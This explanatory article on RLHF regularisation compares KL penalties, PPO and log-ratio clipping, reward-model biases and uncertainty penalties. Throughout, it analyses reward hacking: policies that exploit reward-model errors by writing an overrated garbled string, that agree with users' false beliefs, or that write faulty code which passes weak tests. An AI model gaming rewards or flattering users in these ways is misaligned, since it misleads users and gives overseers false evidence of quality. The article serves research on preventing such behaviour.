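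The average weight is a better warning sign in this case. It should be close to 1 but is only 0.35, because the missing string accounts for the other 0.65. Many programs divide the weights by their sum to reduce noise, which hides the shortfall, so developers should check the average before rescaling.

A low effective sample size can mean that the two distributions overlap too little, or that they don't overlap at all for some responses. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing these problems. If the overlap is thin, more samples or smaller weights can help, at some loss of accuracy. If the base distribution never produces a response that the policy writes, truncating the weights only makes the estimate look stable. In that case, developers can at best calculate upper and lower limits, based on assumptions about how quickly the reward can change between similar responses.

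### Relative density ratios

Another way to avoid enormous ratios is to compare the policy with a mixture of the policy and the base distribution. If the policy makes up a share m of the mixture, the relative density ratio is

P / ( m·P + (1 − m)·B ) = w / ( m·w + 1 − m )

It can never exceed 1/m. A discriminator can learn it more easily because the mixture always contains some of the policy's responses, so the two sets of samples overlap. With m = 0.1, the relative ratio has these values:

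| Ordinary ratio w | Relative ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 5,000 | 9.98 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 |

Chen and colleagues point out that this method is more stable because it estimates a different quantity, the relative ratio. Near its limit, this ratio is almost the same for a response that has become 5,000 times as probable and one that has become 10,000 times as probable. The original ratio can be recovered by algebra, but an error of 0.1% in the relative ratio would be enough to confuse the two responses.

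This may be a good trade for a monitoring system that only has to detect policy drift, but it is a poor one for a penalty meant to counter reward errors on rare text. If the penalty were λ times the relative ratio, with λ and m both 0.1, it could never exceed 1 point, and the garbled string would keep at least 9 of its 10 points. Tang and colleagues instead keep the ordinary log-ratio and clip its extreme values.

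## What clipping does to the penalty

Clipping replaces any number outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. RLHF software clips two quantities, and papers often call both operations "clipping."

| | Log-ratio clipping | PPO's clip |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the current policy with | the frozen reference model | the policy that wrote the latest batch |
| Limits | the size of the penalty | the change made using one batch |

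"Trust region" adds to the confusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the term for RLHF's KL penalty, while *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) uses it for the range that PPO's clip allows. Tang and colleagues even cite the original PPO paper as a source for log-ratio clipping. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), distinguishes the two more clearly by explaining that the KL penalty discourages unlikely responses, while PPO's clip is meant to limit the size of each update.

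### PPO's clip and the previous policy

PPO generates a batch of responses, saves a copy of the policy that wrote them, and then takes several gradient steps on the batch. For each token, let u be the current policy's probability divided by the saved copy's, and let A be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min{ u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A }

With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more probable than when the batch began, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less probable. PPO then generates a new batch and saves a new copy, so u starts again at 1.

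The reference model does not appear in this formula, so the allowed changes compound. Suppose the garbled string in the three-response example is a single token, and each batch raises its probability by the full 20%:

| Batches | Multiple of reference probability | Probability | Log-ratio to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.012% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.062% | 1.8 |
| 25 | 95 | 0.95% | 4.6 |
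| 40 | 1,470 | 15% | 7.3 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 91% | 9.1 |

No single batch exceeds the limit, but after 50 batches the policy writes the garbled string nine times out of ten. Real training would probably take longer, because most early batches would not contain the string. The probability of a longer response can change faster, since the clip applies to each token separately. If every token of a 20-token response becomes 1.2 times as probable, the whole response becomes 38 times as probable after one batch.

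*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that u approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks, so the clip eventually has no effect on training, whereas a KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If the garbled string's probability grew by 5% per batch, it would go from 0.01% to nearly 100% in 189 batches without reaching the clip.

PPO's clip does not strictly limit individual updates. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that a token's probability ratio between the new and old policies can still leave the chosen range. Clipping removes only that token's own gradient, and because all tokens share the same weights, gradients from other tokens can push the ratio further.

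Clipping does not apply to tokens that the policy did not sample. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan et al., 2025) gives an example with four possible tokens. Over several iterations, their probabilities change from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. The first token, which the policy sampled, has a ratio of 0.96, well inside the clipping range, but the second and fourth tokens, which started with almost no probability, have gained 0.11 between them.

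### What each method protects against

PPO's clip mainly keeps training stable, and a small KL penalty is a poor substitute for it. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested the clip and the penalty on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The two runs with neither the importance ratio nor the clip collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps.

Another run used GRPO with one update per batch, so u was always 1 and the clip never took effect. The run had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward still fell to zero around step 900. The paper's explanation is that the penalty limits the average distance from the reference model but doesn't stop individual updates to which the policy is especially sensitive.

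That may be right, but the penalty was very weak. At β = 0.001, even a response with a log-ratio of 9.2 loses less than 0.01 points. A run with a larger β would better test whether the KL penalty can prevent this kind of collapse.

### Newer clips can allow faster drift

Several recent methods change the range of PPO's clip, usually to let rare tokens become more probable. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets the upper limit farther from 1 than the lower limit. Su and colleagues ran it with limits of 0.8 and 1.28.

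Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, derive an asymmetric range for u by applying the k3 formula to the current and previous policies. They keep a token's gradient only if u − 1 − log u is at most their threshold of 0.07, so u can range from 0.671 to 1.422.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, make the range depend on q, the token's probability under the previous policy. The upper limit is

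u ≤ ½ + ½ · √(1 + 4ε/q), with a maximum of 10

This lets the probabilities of the rarest tokens change by the largest factor. With ε = 0.2, for example, a token with 1% probability can become five times as probable in one update, while a token with 50% probability can become only 1.3 times as probable.

The table shows the fewest updates in which the garbled string could go from 0.01% to at least 50% if each update reached the upper limit exactly:

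| Clip | Upper limit on u | Fewest updates |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.2 | 47 |
| DAPO | 1.28 | 35 |
| k3 clip, threshold 0.07 | 1.422 | 25 |
| Dynamic limits, ε = 0.2 | 10, falling as the token becomes common | 7 |

These figures compare what the clips permit. Actual drift also depends on the reward, the learning rate and how often the policy samples the string. Wu and colleagues' main results cover accuracy, entropy and response length, but not distance from the reference model. DAPO and the method in *DCPO* have no KL penalty, so neither loss includes the reference model.

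These methods were designed and tested mostly on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. In that setting, a rare token that leads to a correct answer is worth reinforcing quickly. With a learned reward model, the same methods can also quickly reinforce rare tokens that the reward model scores too highly.

Other methods clip according to a divergence between the two policies instead of a ratio. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that PPO's clip restricts low-probability tokens too much and high-probability tokens too little. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, the change exceeds the usual ratio limit, although it is only 0.02 percentage points. A 19-point drop from 99% to 80% stays within the limit.

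This is a sensible criticism of PPO's clip as a measure of update size, but a divergence limit has the same weakness as the KL penalty on rare responses. Raising the garbled string's probability from 0.01% to 1% in one update changes the KL divergence by only 0.036 nats, so a limit of 0.05 nats would allow it.

Su and colleagues add a clip based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They discard a token's gradient if the entropy at that position differs by more than 5% from its value under the previous policy. This accounts for changes in the probabilities of unsampled tokens, but 5% changes can still compound, doubling the entropy in 15 updates. Two distributions can also have the same entropy and favour completely different tokens.

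PPO's clip may still slow drift towards rare text indirectly. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never become 20% more probable, so the upper limit affects only less common tokens. Some researchers conjecture that GRPO's clip favours behaviour that is already probable, which would explain why training on random rewards sometimes improves a model, but others argue that the clip does not explain these gains (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*). Mao and colleagues found that two checkpoints improved by different amounts when trained on identical responses and random rewards, so the starting model matters too. Even if the conjecture is right, the clip would only slow the compounding in the table.

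### Clipping the log-ratio to the reference model

Log-ratio clipping changes the penalty itself. With w again for the density ratio between the policy and the reference model, the training reward becomes

R = r − β · clip(log w, −τ, τ)

so the deduction never exceeds βτ. The bonus for responses that have become rarer has the same limit.

Clipping is meant to reduce noise in the penalty. In the earlier example of a policy that writes the garbled string 1% of the time, the true KL divergence is 0.036 nats and a single sampled log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.46. Clipping at τ = 2 cuts the standard deviation to 0.20, but it also lowers the average to 0.010 nats, and collecting more samples does not correct this.

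Tang and colleagues analyse this trade-off by bounding the gap between two quantities. The first is what a developer measures, the average proxy reward minus the clipped penalty on a finite sample. The second is what the developer wants to know, the average true reward minus the exact penalty. The bound is the sum of a sampling error, a clipping error and the reward model's error. They bound the last of these using the coverage coefficient, as described earlier.

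For n prompts with K responses each, and a permitted failure probability of δ, define

α = √( log(4/δ) / (2n) ) + √( log(4/δ) / (2nK) )

The two terms that depend on τ are then

sampling error ≤ (1 + 2βτ) · α

clipping error ≤ β · mean of max{ 0, |log w| − τ }

The sampling bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers can be from its expected value when each number lies in a known range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a clipped penalty between −βτ and βτ, each response contributes a number in a range of width 1 + 2βτ. Without clipping, Tang and colleagues would have to assume a limit on the log-ratio to get such a range.

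More samples shrink α. More responses per prompt reduce only the right-hand term of α, because they provide no information about prompts the developer did not sample. The clipping error does not depend on n or K, so it remains even with unlimited data. It requires only that the log-ratio have a finite average magnitude.

### The threshold that minimises the bound

Raising τ by a small amount increases the sampling bound by 2βα times that amount. It reduces the clipping bound by β times the same amount for every response still beyond the threshold. The two changes cancel when

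share of responses with |log w| > τ = 2α

The best τ is therefore a quantile of the log-ratio's magnitude under the policy. The coefficient β cancels out, so the recommended share depends only on the sample sizes and the confidence level.

With 1,000 prompts, 4 responses per prompt and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), log(4/0.05) ≈ 4.38, the two square roots are 0.047 and 0.023, and 2α ≈ 0.14. The rule therefore sets τ at roughly the 86th percentile of log-ratio magnitudes and clips about the top 14%.

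| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Share clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4 | All (τ = 0) |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 14% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4% |
| 197,000 | 4 | 1% |

The rows with 4,000 responses in total show why the theory favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. If every response takes the same compute, one response per prompt gives the tightest bound. If reading a new prompt takes extra compute, the best number of responses per prompt is the ratio of reading compute to generation compute, raised to the power 2/3. For example, if reading a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the best number is four.

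Tang and colleagues report no experiments, so they do not test the rule. They suggest calculating the quantile from a batch of responses, but call this a heuristic because their theorems assume that τ was fixed before anyone saw the batch. Choosing τ on separate data would meet that condition.

The rule also clips more than accurate estimation requires, at least in ordinary cases. Suppose log w is roughly normal with a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of 4.5, as in the earlier calculation, and that all prompts are alike. With 1,000 prompts and 4 responses each, the rule sets τ at about 14.8. Clipping then biases the estimated KL divergence downward by about 0.32 nats, more than four times the unclipped estimate's standard error of 0.07. The rule clips this much because Hoeffding's inequality uses the full range of possible values and ignores how rarely the extremes occur.

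### Optimising against a clipped penalty

The derivation holds the policy fixed while τ varies. This is reasonable for evaluating a finished policy, and Tang and colleagues say they study the trained policy in deployment, not its training. But if developers use the clipped penalty as a training objective, the policy will change with τ. The following argument concerns that use and is not a result from their paper.

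A policy that always writes one response with proxy reward r gets a clipped score of at least r − βτ, however improbable that response was under the reference model. The exact penalty keeps growing as the response becomes rarer, but the clipped penalty is at most βτ, so any reward error that exceeds βτ by enough will outweigh it.

In the three-response example with β = 1.5, the best policy under the exact penalty writes the garbled string about 7% of the time and scores 0.24. Always writing the string would score 10 − 1.5 · 9.2 = −3.8. Clipping at τ = 5 reduces the deduction from 13.8 to 7.5, so always writing the string scores 2.5, about ten times the best score under the exact penalty.

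The best policy under the clipped penalty scores slightly more than that, because it earns bonuses for occasionally writing the two readable answers:

| τ | Score for always writing the garbled string | Garbled string under the best policy | Best score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | −3.8 | 7% | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 7% | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 44% | 0.34 | −2.09 |
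| 6 | 1.0 | 79% | 1.31 | −3.93 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 2.61 | −4.61 |

Clipping has no effect on the best policy until τ falls to about 7.2, where the best policy changes abruptly. Training in small steps might not make that jump at τ = 7, because the string's log-ratio at the exact optimum is 6.5, which is below the threshold. At τ = 5 or 6, the penalty stops growing before the policy reaches the exact optimum, so it doesn't keep the policy from moving past that point.

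Tang and colleagues' rule would set τ much lower than any of these values. Under the exact optimum, the ordinary answer has a log-ratio magnitude of 0.16, the better answer 0.51 and the garbled string 6.5. Clipping the top 14% puts τ at 0.51, so the maximum deduction is 0.76 points and a policy that always writes the garbled string scores 9.2.

Calibrating the threshold at the start of training would be even worse. Every log-ratio is zero at that point, so every quantile is zero too. The rule would set τ to 0, which switches the penalty off.

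With τ = 5, a policy that always writes the garbled string has a clipping error of 1.5 · (9.2 − 5) = 6.3 points, which is the difference between its clipped score of 2.5 and its exact score of −3.8. The bound allows for an error this large, but a developer who looks only at the clipped score would not see the error.

Tang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for policies chosen after seeing the evaluation data. Choosing among 100 saved checkpoints, for example, makes the sampling error about 50% larger than for a single fixed policy. This version still includes the chosen policy's clipping error and does not limit how large training can make that error.

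Clipping could do the most damage on text where the exact penalty works best. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring string of nearly random tokens with a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. With β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote that string would lose 134 points under the exact penalty, but only 1 point with clipping at τ = 10. Training would still have to find the string, but clipping would then remove most of the penalty that discourages the policy from writing it.

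Some software calculates the penalty token by token, and clipping each token's log-ratio is much less drastic than clipping the total. If the garbled string were ten tokens long and the reference model gave each token a probability of about 0.4, a fine-tuned model that always produced the string would have a log-ratio of about 0.92 on every token. A limit of 5 per token would change nothing, while a limit of 5 on the whole response would remove nearly half the penalty.

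Clipping at the same threshold weakens a chi-squared penalty less, because its deduction is λw, which can still rise to λ · e^τ. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 5, the maximum deduction is 14.8 points, more than the garbled string's 10 points. The best policy at that λ makes the string 100 times as probable as before, a log-ratio of 4.6. A policy trained with this deduction would therefore settle there, below the clipping threshold of 5.

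### What happens to the gradient

The effect on training also depends on whether the software treats the clipped penalty as part of the reward or differentiates it as part of the loss. With τ = 5, the coefficients on the gradient of a response's log-probability, where positive values push the probability down, are:

| Version | log w = 2 | log w = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact k1 in the reward | 2 | 8 |
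| Clipped k1 in the reward | 2 | 5 |
| Clipped k2 in the loss | 2 | 0 |
| Clipped k1 in the loss | 1 | 0 |

A clipped function is flat beyond the threshold, so its derivative there is zero. If the software clips the log-ratio before squaring it for k2 in the loss, the penalty has no gradient on the responses that have drifted furthest. Once the garbled string's log-ratio passes 5, the penalty affects it only through the gradient on other responses.

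When k1 is in the loss, the unclipped penalty pushes equally on every response and has no net effect. Clipping makes the penalty harmful, because it then pushes down only the responses within the threshold. Since probabilities must sum to one, this makes the clipped responses more probable on average.

Once clipped, the penalty is a constant deduction of βτ from the reward. It still discourages the response, but no longer grows as the response becomes more common. In the example with β = 1.5 and τ = 5, training would settle where all three responses have the same adjusted reward. The garbled string's adjusted reward is fixed at 2.5, and bonuses raise the other two to 2.5 when the string has a probability of 79%.

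This differs from the 92% in the table because the reward version follows only part of the clipped objective's gradient. The full gradient also includes a coefficient of 1 for every response within the threshold. In the exact penalty, this term covers all responses and averages to zero, so software can safely omit it. After clipping, it no longer averages to zero, and omitting it slightly strengthens the penalty on clipped responses. This is equivalent to raising τ by 1 in the objective, but the policy still writes the garbled string most of the time.

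Developers who want a less noisy KL estimate can clip the one they use for monitoring and keep the exact log-ratio in the training reward. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's method, which calculates the divergence exactly at each position, also reduces noise without capping the penalty. If training does use a clipped penalty, developers can record the unclipped average and the share of responses with log-ratios beyond τ. In the example with τ = 5, that share would rise from zero to 79%, although no deduction exceeded 7.5 points.

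## Errors the penalty misses and good answers it suppresses

Even without clipping, a density penalty depends only on how probable a response is. The reward model can be wrong about text that the reference model often produces, and the penalty is then too weak. It is too strong when a correct response is rare.

### Errors on ordinary text

Reward models tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five open reward models. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. Depending on the model, the user's wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. The figure was 31% for the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by accuracy.

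The same reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". An older model gave higher scores to long answers, while several newer ones, trained to avoid that bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

All of these answers are fluent, ordinary text, so a density penalty hardly affects them. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time. The reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time. A policy that always agrees is only 1.2 nats from the reference model, compared with 9.2 for one that always writes the garbled string, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy agrees more than 99.9%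 of the time. A chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.1, about the best value in the three-response example, lets the policy agree every time, as does a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A support cut-off has no effect because it allows both answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change for any behaviour of this kind. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting responses. Under the optimal KL-penalised policy, the probability of agreeing changes by

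p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀

In the example this is 0.3 · 0.7 · 1.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24. When β is large, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward, but when β is small, a few flattering responses with very high scores can raise it even if corrections score higher on average. The factor p · (1 − p) keeps the change small when the reference model nearly always corrects the user. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the rise at β = 1 would be 1.7 percentage points.

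Some of these preferences come from the labels. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined a preference dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each pair. Across reward models and chatbots used as judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was over 50% for vague or jargon-filled answers and about 15% for lists.

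Density penalties address rare text, and one defence of them is that developers can deal with common errors separately. Common errors are easier to find, since about 180 of 600 labelled responses to prompts like the one above would agree with the user. But more labels help only if the labellers don't share the bias, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did.

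### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

Developers can also change the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the usual optimum that does not agree with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. Deducting a calculated amount from the reward for responses that agree with false beliefs produces this policy. In the example above, deducting 1 point returns the agreement rate to 30%. Someone must still decide which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it.

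Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases by editing the reward model's internal vectors. For length, for example, they averaged the vectors for long answers and for short answers separately, took the difference as the direction for length, and deleted that component before the model computed a score. This reduced biases about length, doubt and the order of answers with little effect on overall accuracy. It did not work for flattery, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

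Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that rank the exaggerated answer lower. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained. Written principles don't guarantee a fix either. *From Constitutions to Control*, a 2026 paper on interpretable rewards, fitted a reward model to preferences that a language model expressed under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages flattery, but the fitted model still rewarded it. The researchers then tried a version that forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviour.

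Successfully correcting one error can also push the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and deducted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Every run had a KL penalty with β = 0.02, which did not prevent the shift. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from shorter answers leaving less room to reason.

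Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The difference appears only in the responses of a policy that has optimised the corrected reward. They recommend testing each correction with at least two reference models, using training or best-of-n selection, and recording changes in length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they examined had enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere.

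### When the reference model did not write the reward data

Density penalties also protect less when the reference model did not write the answers in the reward model's training data. Zhai and colleagues note that these answers may come from the starting model, a stronger model such as GPT-4, or people. They use the starting model as a substitute for this mixture because it was fine-tuned on some of the same data.

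The mismatch can also arise over successive rounds of training. Suppose developers keep the old reward model but adopt a new reference checkpoint from a run that had begun to overoptimise, and that checkpoint writes the garbled string 10% of the time. A policy that always writes the string now has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference, instead of 9.2. At β = 1, it scores 7.7 points after the penalty, compared with 0.8 under the original reference.

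Switching to a different starting model may also raise or lower rewards because of its style alone. Fein and colleagues compared reward scores with how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

The most direct remedy is to collect new preference labels on the current policy's responses, and Gao and colleagues' calculation suggests that repeated rounds would keep helping. But human labels are expensive. Some pipelines instead use an existing reward model to label the new responses, which reduces human work, but the labels are only as reliable as that model is on the new text.

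A cheaper option is to update the reference model. This stops the penalty from pulling the policy back to an old starting point, but it also weakens the total constraint. If each stage reaches the KL optimum with the same reward, the exponents add up:

after k stages: π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

Five stages at β = 5 therefore give the same policy as one stage at β = 1. In the three-response example, that policy writes the garbled string 65% of the time, while a single stage at β = 5 would write it less than 0.1% of the time. Updating the reference is much safer if the reward model also becomes accurate near the new policy.

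### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama combine both changes in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They observe that a reward model with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere. Ordinary training makes it as accurate as possible on the responses in its dataset. As the policy changes, the best reward model for its responses changes too, and even unlimited labels on the old responses would not produce the new one.

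Their correction multiplies each preference pair's loss by

w(y⁺) · w(y⁻)

where w is the current policy's probability of a response divided by the probability under the model that wrote the labelled responses. With enough data, minimising this loss gives the best reward model for the current policy. Retraining after every update would cost too much, so they do it in stages. After every 100,000 samples, they retrain the reward model, make the current policy the new reference, and reset PPO's critic and optimiser.

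An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the reference answers in each dataset:

| Task and policy | Starting model | PPO or GRPO | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
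| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the top row averages results over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. The gains on summaries are large and consistent, but the gains on chat are small enough that more seeds would be useful. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

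A separate test with one seed shows where the improvement came from:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with an updated reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Updating the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Lowering β in ordinary PPO also helped but didn't match the full method. Ackermann and colleagues say that the "reference resets" in ProRL, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, are the same as updating the reference in this test.

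It is less clear that the reweighting produced the remaining 4.2 points. To reduce noise, the researchers replaced each density ratio with a relative ratio that can't exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. This caps each pair's weight at 1.0023, and a pair that has become e⁵⁰ times less probable still has a weight of 0.95. Training with these weights is therefore close to ordinary training unless the log-ratios reach hundreds of nats.

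In another test, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% as the power varied from 0.001 to 0.03, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Retraining may therefore help partly because the new reward model makes different random errors, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit. The ablation has no run that retrains with equal weights, so it can't separate this effect from that of the weighting.

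The method also needs the starting model's probability for every labelled response. Developers have these probabilities when their own model wrote the responses, but not when the responses came from people or from models they can't access. The method is therefore better suited to drift during training than to preference data from mixed sources.

### Correct answers the reference model rarely gives

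A penalty on improbable text also discourages correct answers that the reference model seldom finds. This matters most when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, because a rare correct answer then scores as highly as a common one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The KL optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β):

| Correct answers under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
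|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% | 99.998% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty barely affects a problem the reference model solves one time in ten, but it nearly rules out success on a problem the reference model solves once in a million attempts. At β = 0.01 or below, even the rarest answer in the table becomes almost certain.

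A small β may still be too restrictive, because training changes much more than the final answer. If the policy's wording drifts by 0.05 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution is 500 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.001, a penalty summed over those tokens would subtract 0.5 from a maximum reward of 1.

A checker also removes the main reason for staying close to the reference model, because it has no training distribution for the policy to leave and it accepts a correct answer however strange the wording. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, with a perfect checker, the penalty instead selects among policies that all earn the maximum reward. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which keeps the reference model's variety. With no penalty, a policy that repeats one correct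 answer scores just as well.

Checkers also make mistakes. A weak set of software tests may accept a program that works only on the tested inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with such checkers, points out that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, because the penalty doesn't depend on correctness. Suppose 10% of the reference model's programs are correct and another 5% are faulty but pass the tests. With a very small β, a third of the optimal policy's programs are faulty. Correct programs still outnumber faulty ones that pass by two to one, as they did in the reference model, whereas a policy trained without a penalty could end up writing only faulty ones.

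### What published training recipes do

Several recent recipes weaken or omit the KL term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping it because it is too conservative for long reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open-weight language model, reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak or absent penalty can improve results in mathematics. When it uses the penalty, it multiplies the k3 estimator of the KL divergence by an importance weight to correct the gradient. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes a KL term in its formula but sets its coefficient to 0.

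The measured effect of removing the penalty varies. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it made relatively little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model under any of the algorithms tested. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), removing the KL penalty caused a noticeable drop in the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The KL penalty gave the best overall result, an average of 73.7% on a vision benchmark, while a chi-squared penalty did worse than no penalty on several subtasks. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.01, but this doesn't make them equally strong, so the test is weak evidence about which would do better after tuning.

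*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapses without a KL term when the reward comes only at the end and is usually zero. The penalty in that experiment compared the policy with the one that generated the latest batch, rather than with a separate reference model. It therefore worked more like PPO's clip, and the result is not evidence for staying near a fixed reference.

The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker when the reward is computed automatically without checking whether the answer is correct. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies rewards for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own answers. The policy can earn these rewards by always giving the same final answer, whatever the reasoning before it. If that answer is a single token with a reference probability of 1%, the switch adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, even after thousands of tokens of unchanged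 reasoning. A token-by-token KL penalty therefore favours this kind of collapse over one that changes the whole response.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used measures of the model's own confidence as the reward. Like the scores from a flawed reward model, these rewards can rise while the answers get worse, so a KL penalty is still useful. With β = 0.005, the penalty moderately slowed the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and responses at the end of training were longer and more varied than without it.

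### Penalising uncertainty instead of rarity

Developers who have only a learned reward model can instead penalise responses whose scores are uncertain. A rare but correct answer would then avoid the penalty if the available evidence supported its score. Developers can estimate the uncertainty in several ways.

Ensembles, like the one Zhai and colleagues trained, penalize answers on which several reward models disagree. If one of five models gives the garbled string 10 points and the others give it 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so subtracting one standard deviation gives −2. The better answer, which all five score at 1, stays at 1. But if all five models give the garbled string 10 points, the standard deviation is zero and the string keeps its score.

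A last-layer method needs only one reward model. Let h be the vector from which the model's final layer computes a score. The method adds up the products (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ over the training pairs, adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, and calls the result M. The uncertainty of a response is

u = √( hᵀ M⁻¹ h )

The uncertainty estimate is small in directions along which many training pairs differed and large in directions along which none did. It takes far less compute than an ensemble, but it depends on the network's vectors. If the network represents a garbled string almost exactly like a good answer, the string's uncertainty will be low.

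A probabilistic reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, usually a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It can learn a wide distribution where labels conflict, even if the text is common in the training data.

These estimates and density penalties respond to different errors:

| Case | Density penalty | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string that one of five reward models overrates | Large | Large |
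| Rare string that all five overrate equally | Large | None from an ensemble |
| Common answer on which labellers disagree | Small | Large if the method models label noise |
| Flattery that every reward model favours | Small | Small |
| Rare correct answer that all five score alike | Large | None from an ensemble |

### Ensembles that share errors

All five models could realistically overrate the same string. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members can make the same mistakes. The members usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same preference pairs, so they may extrapolate in the same way.

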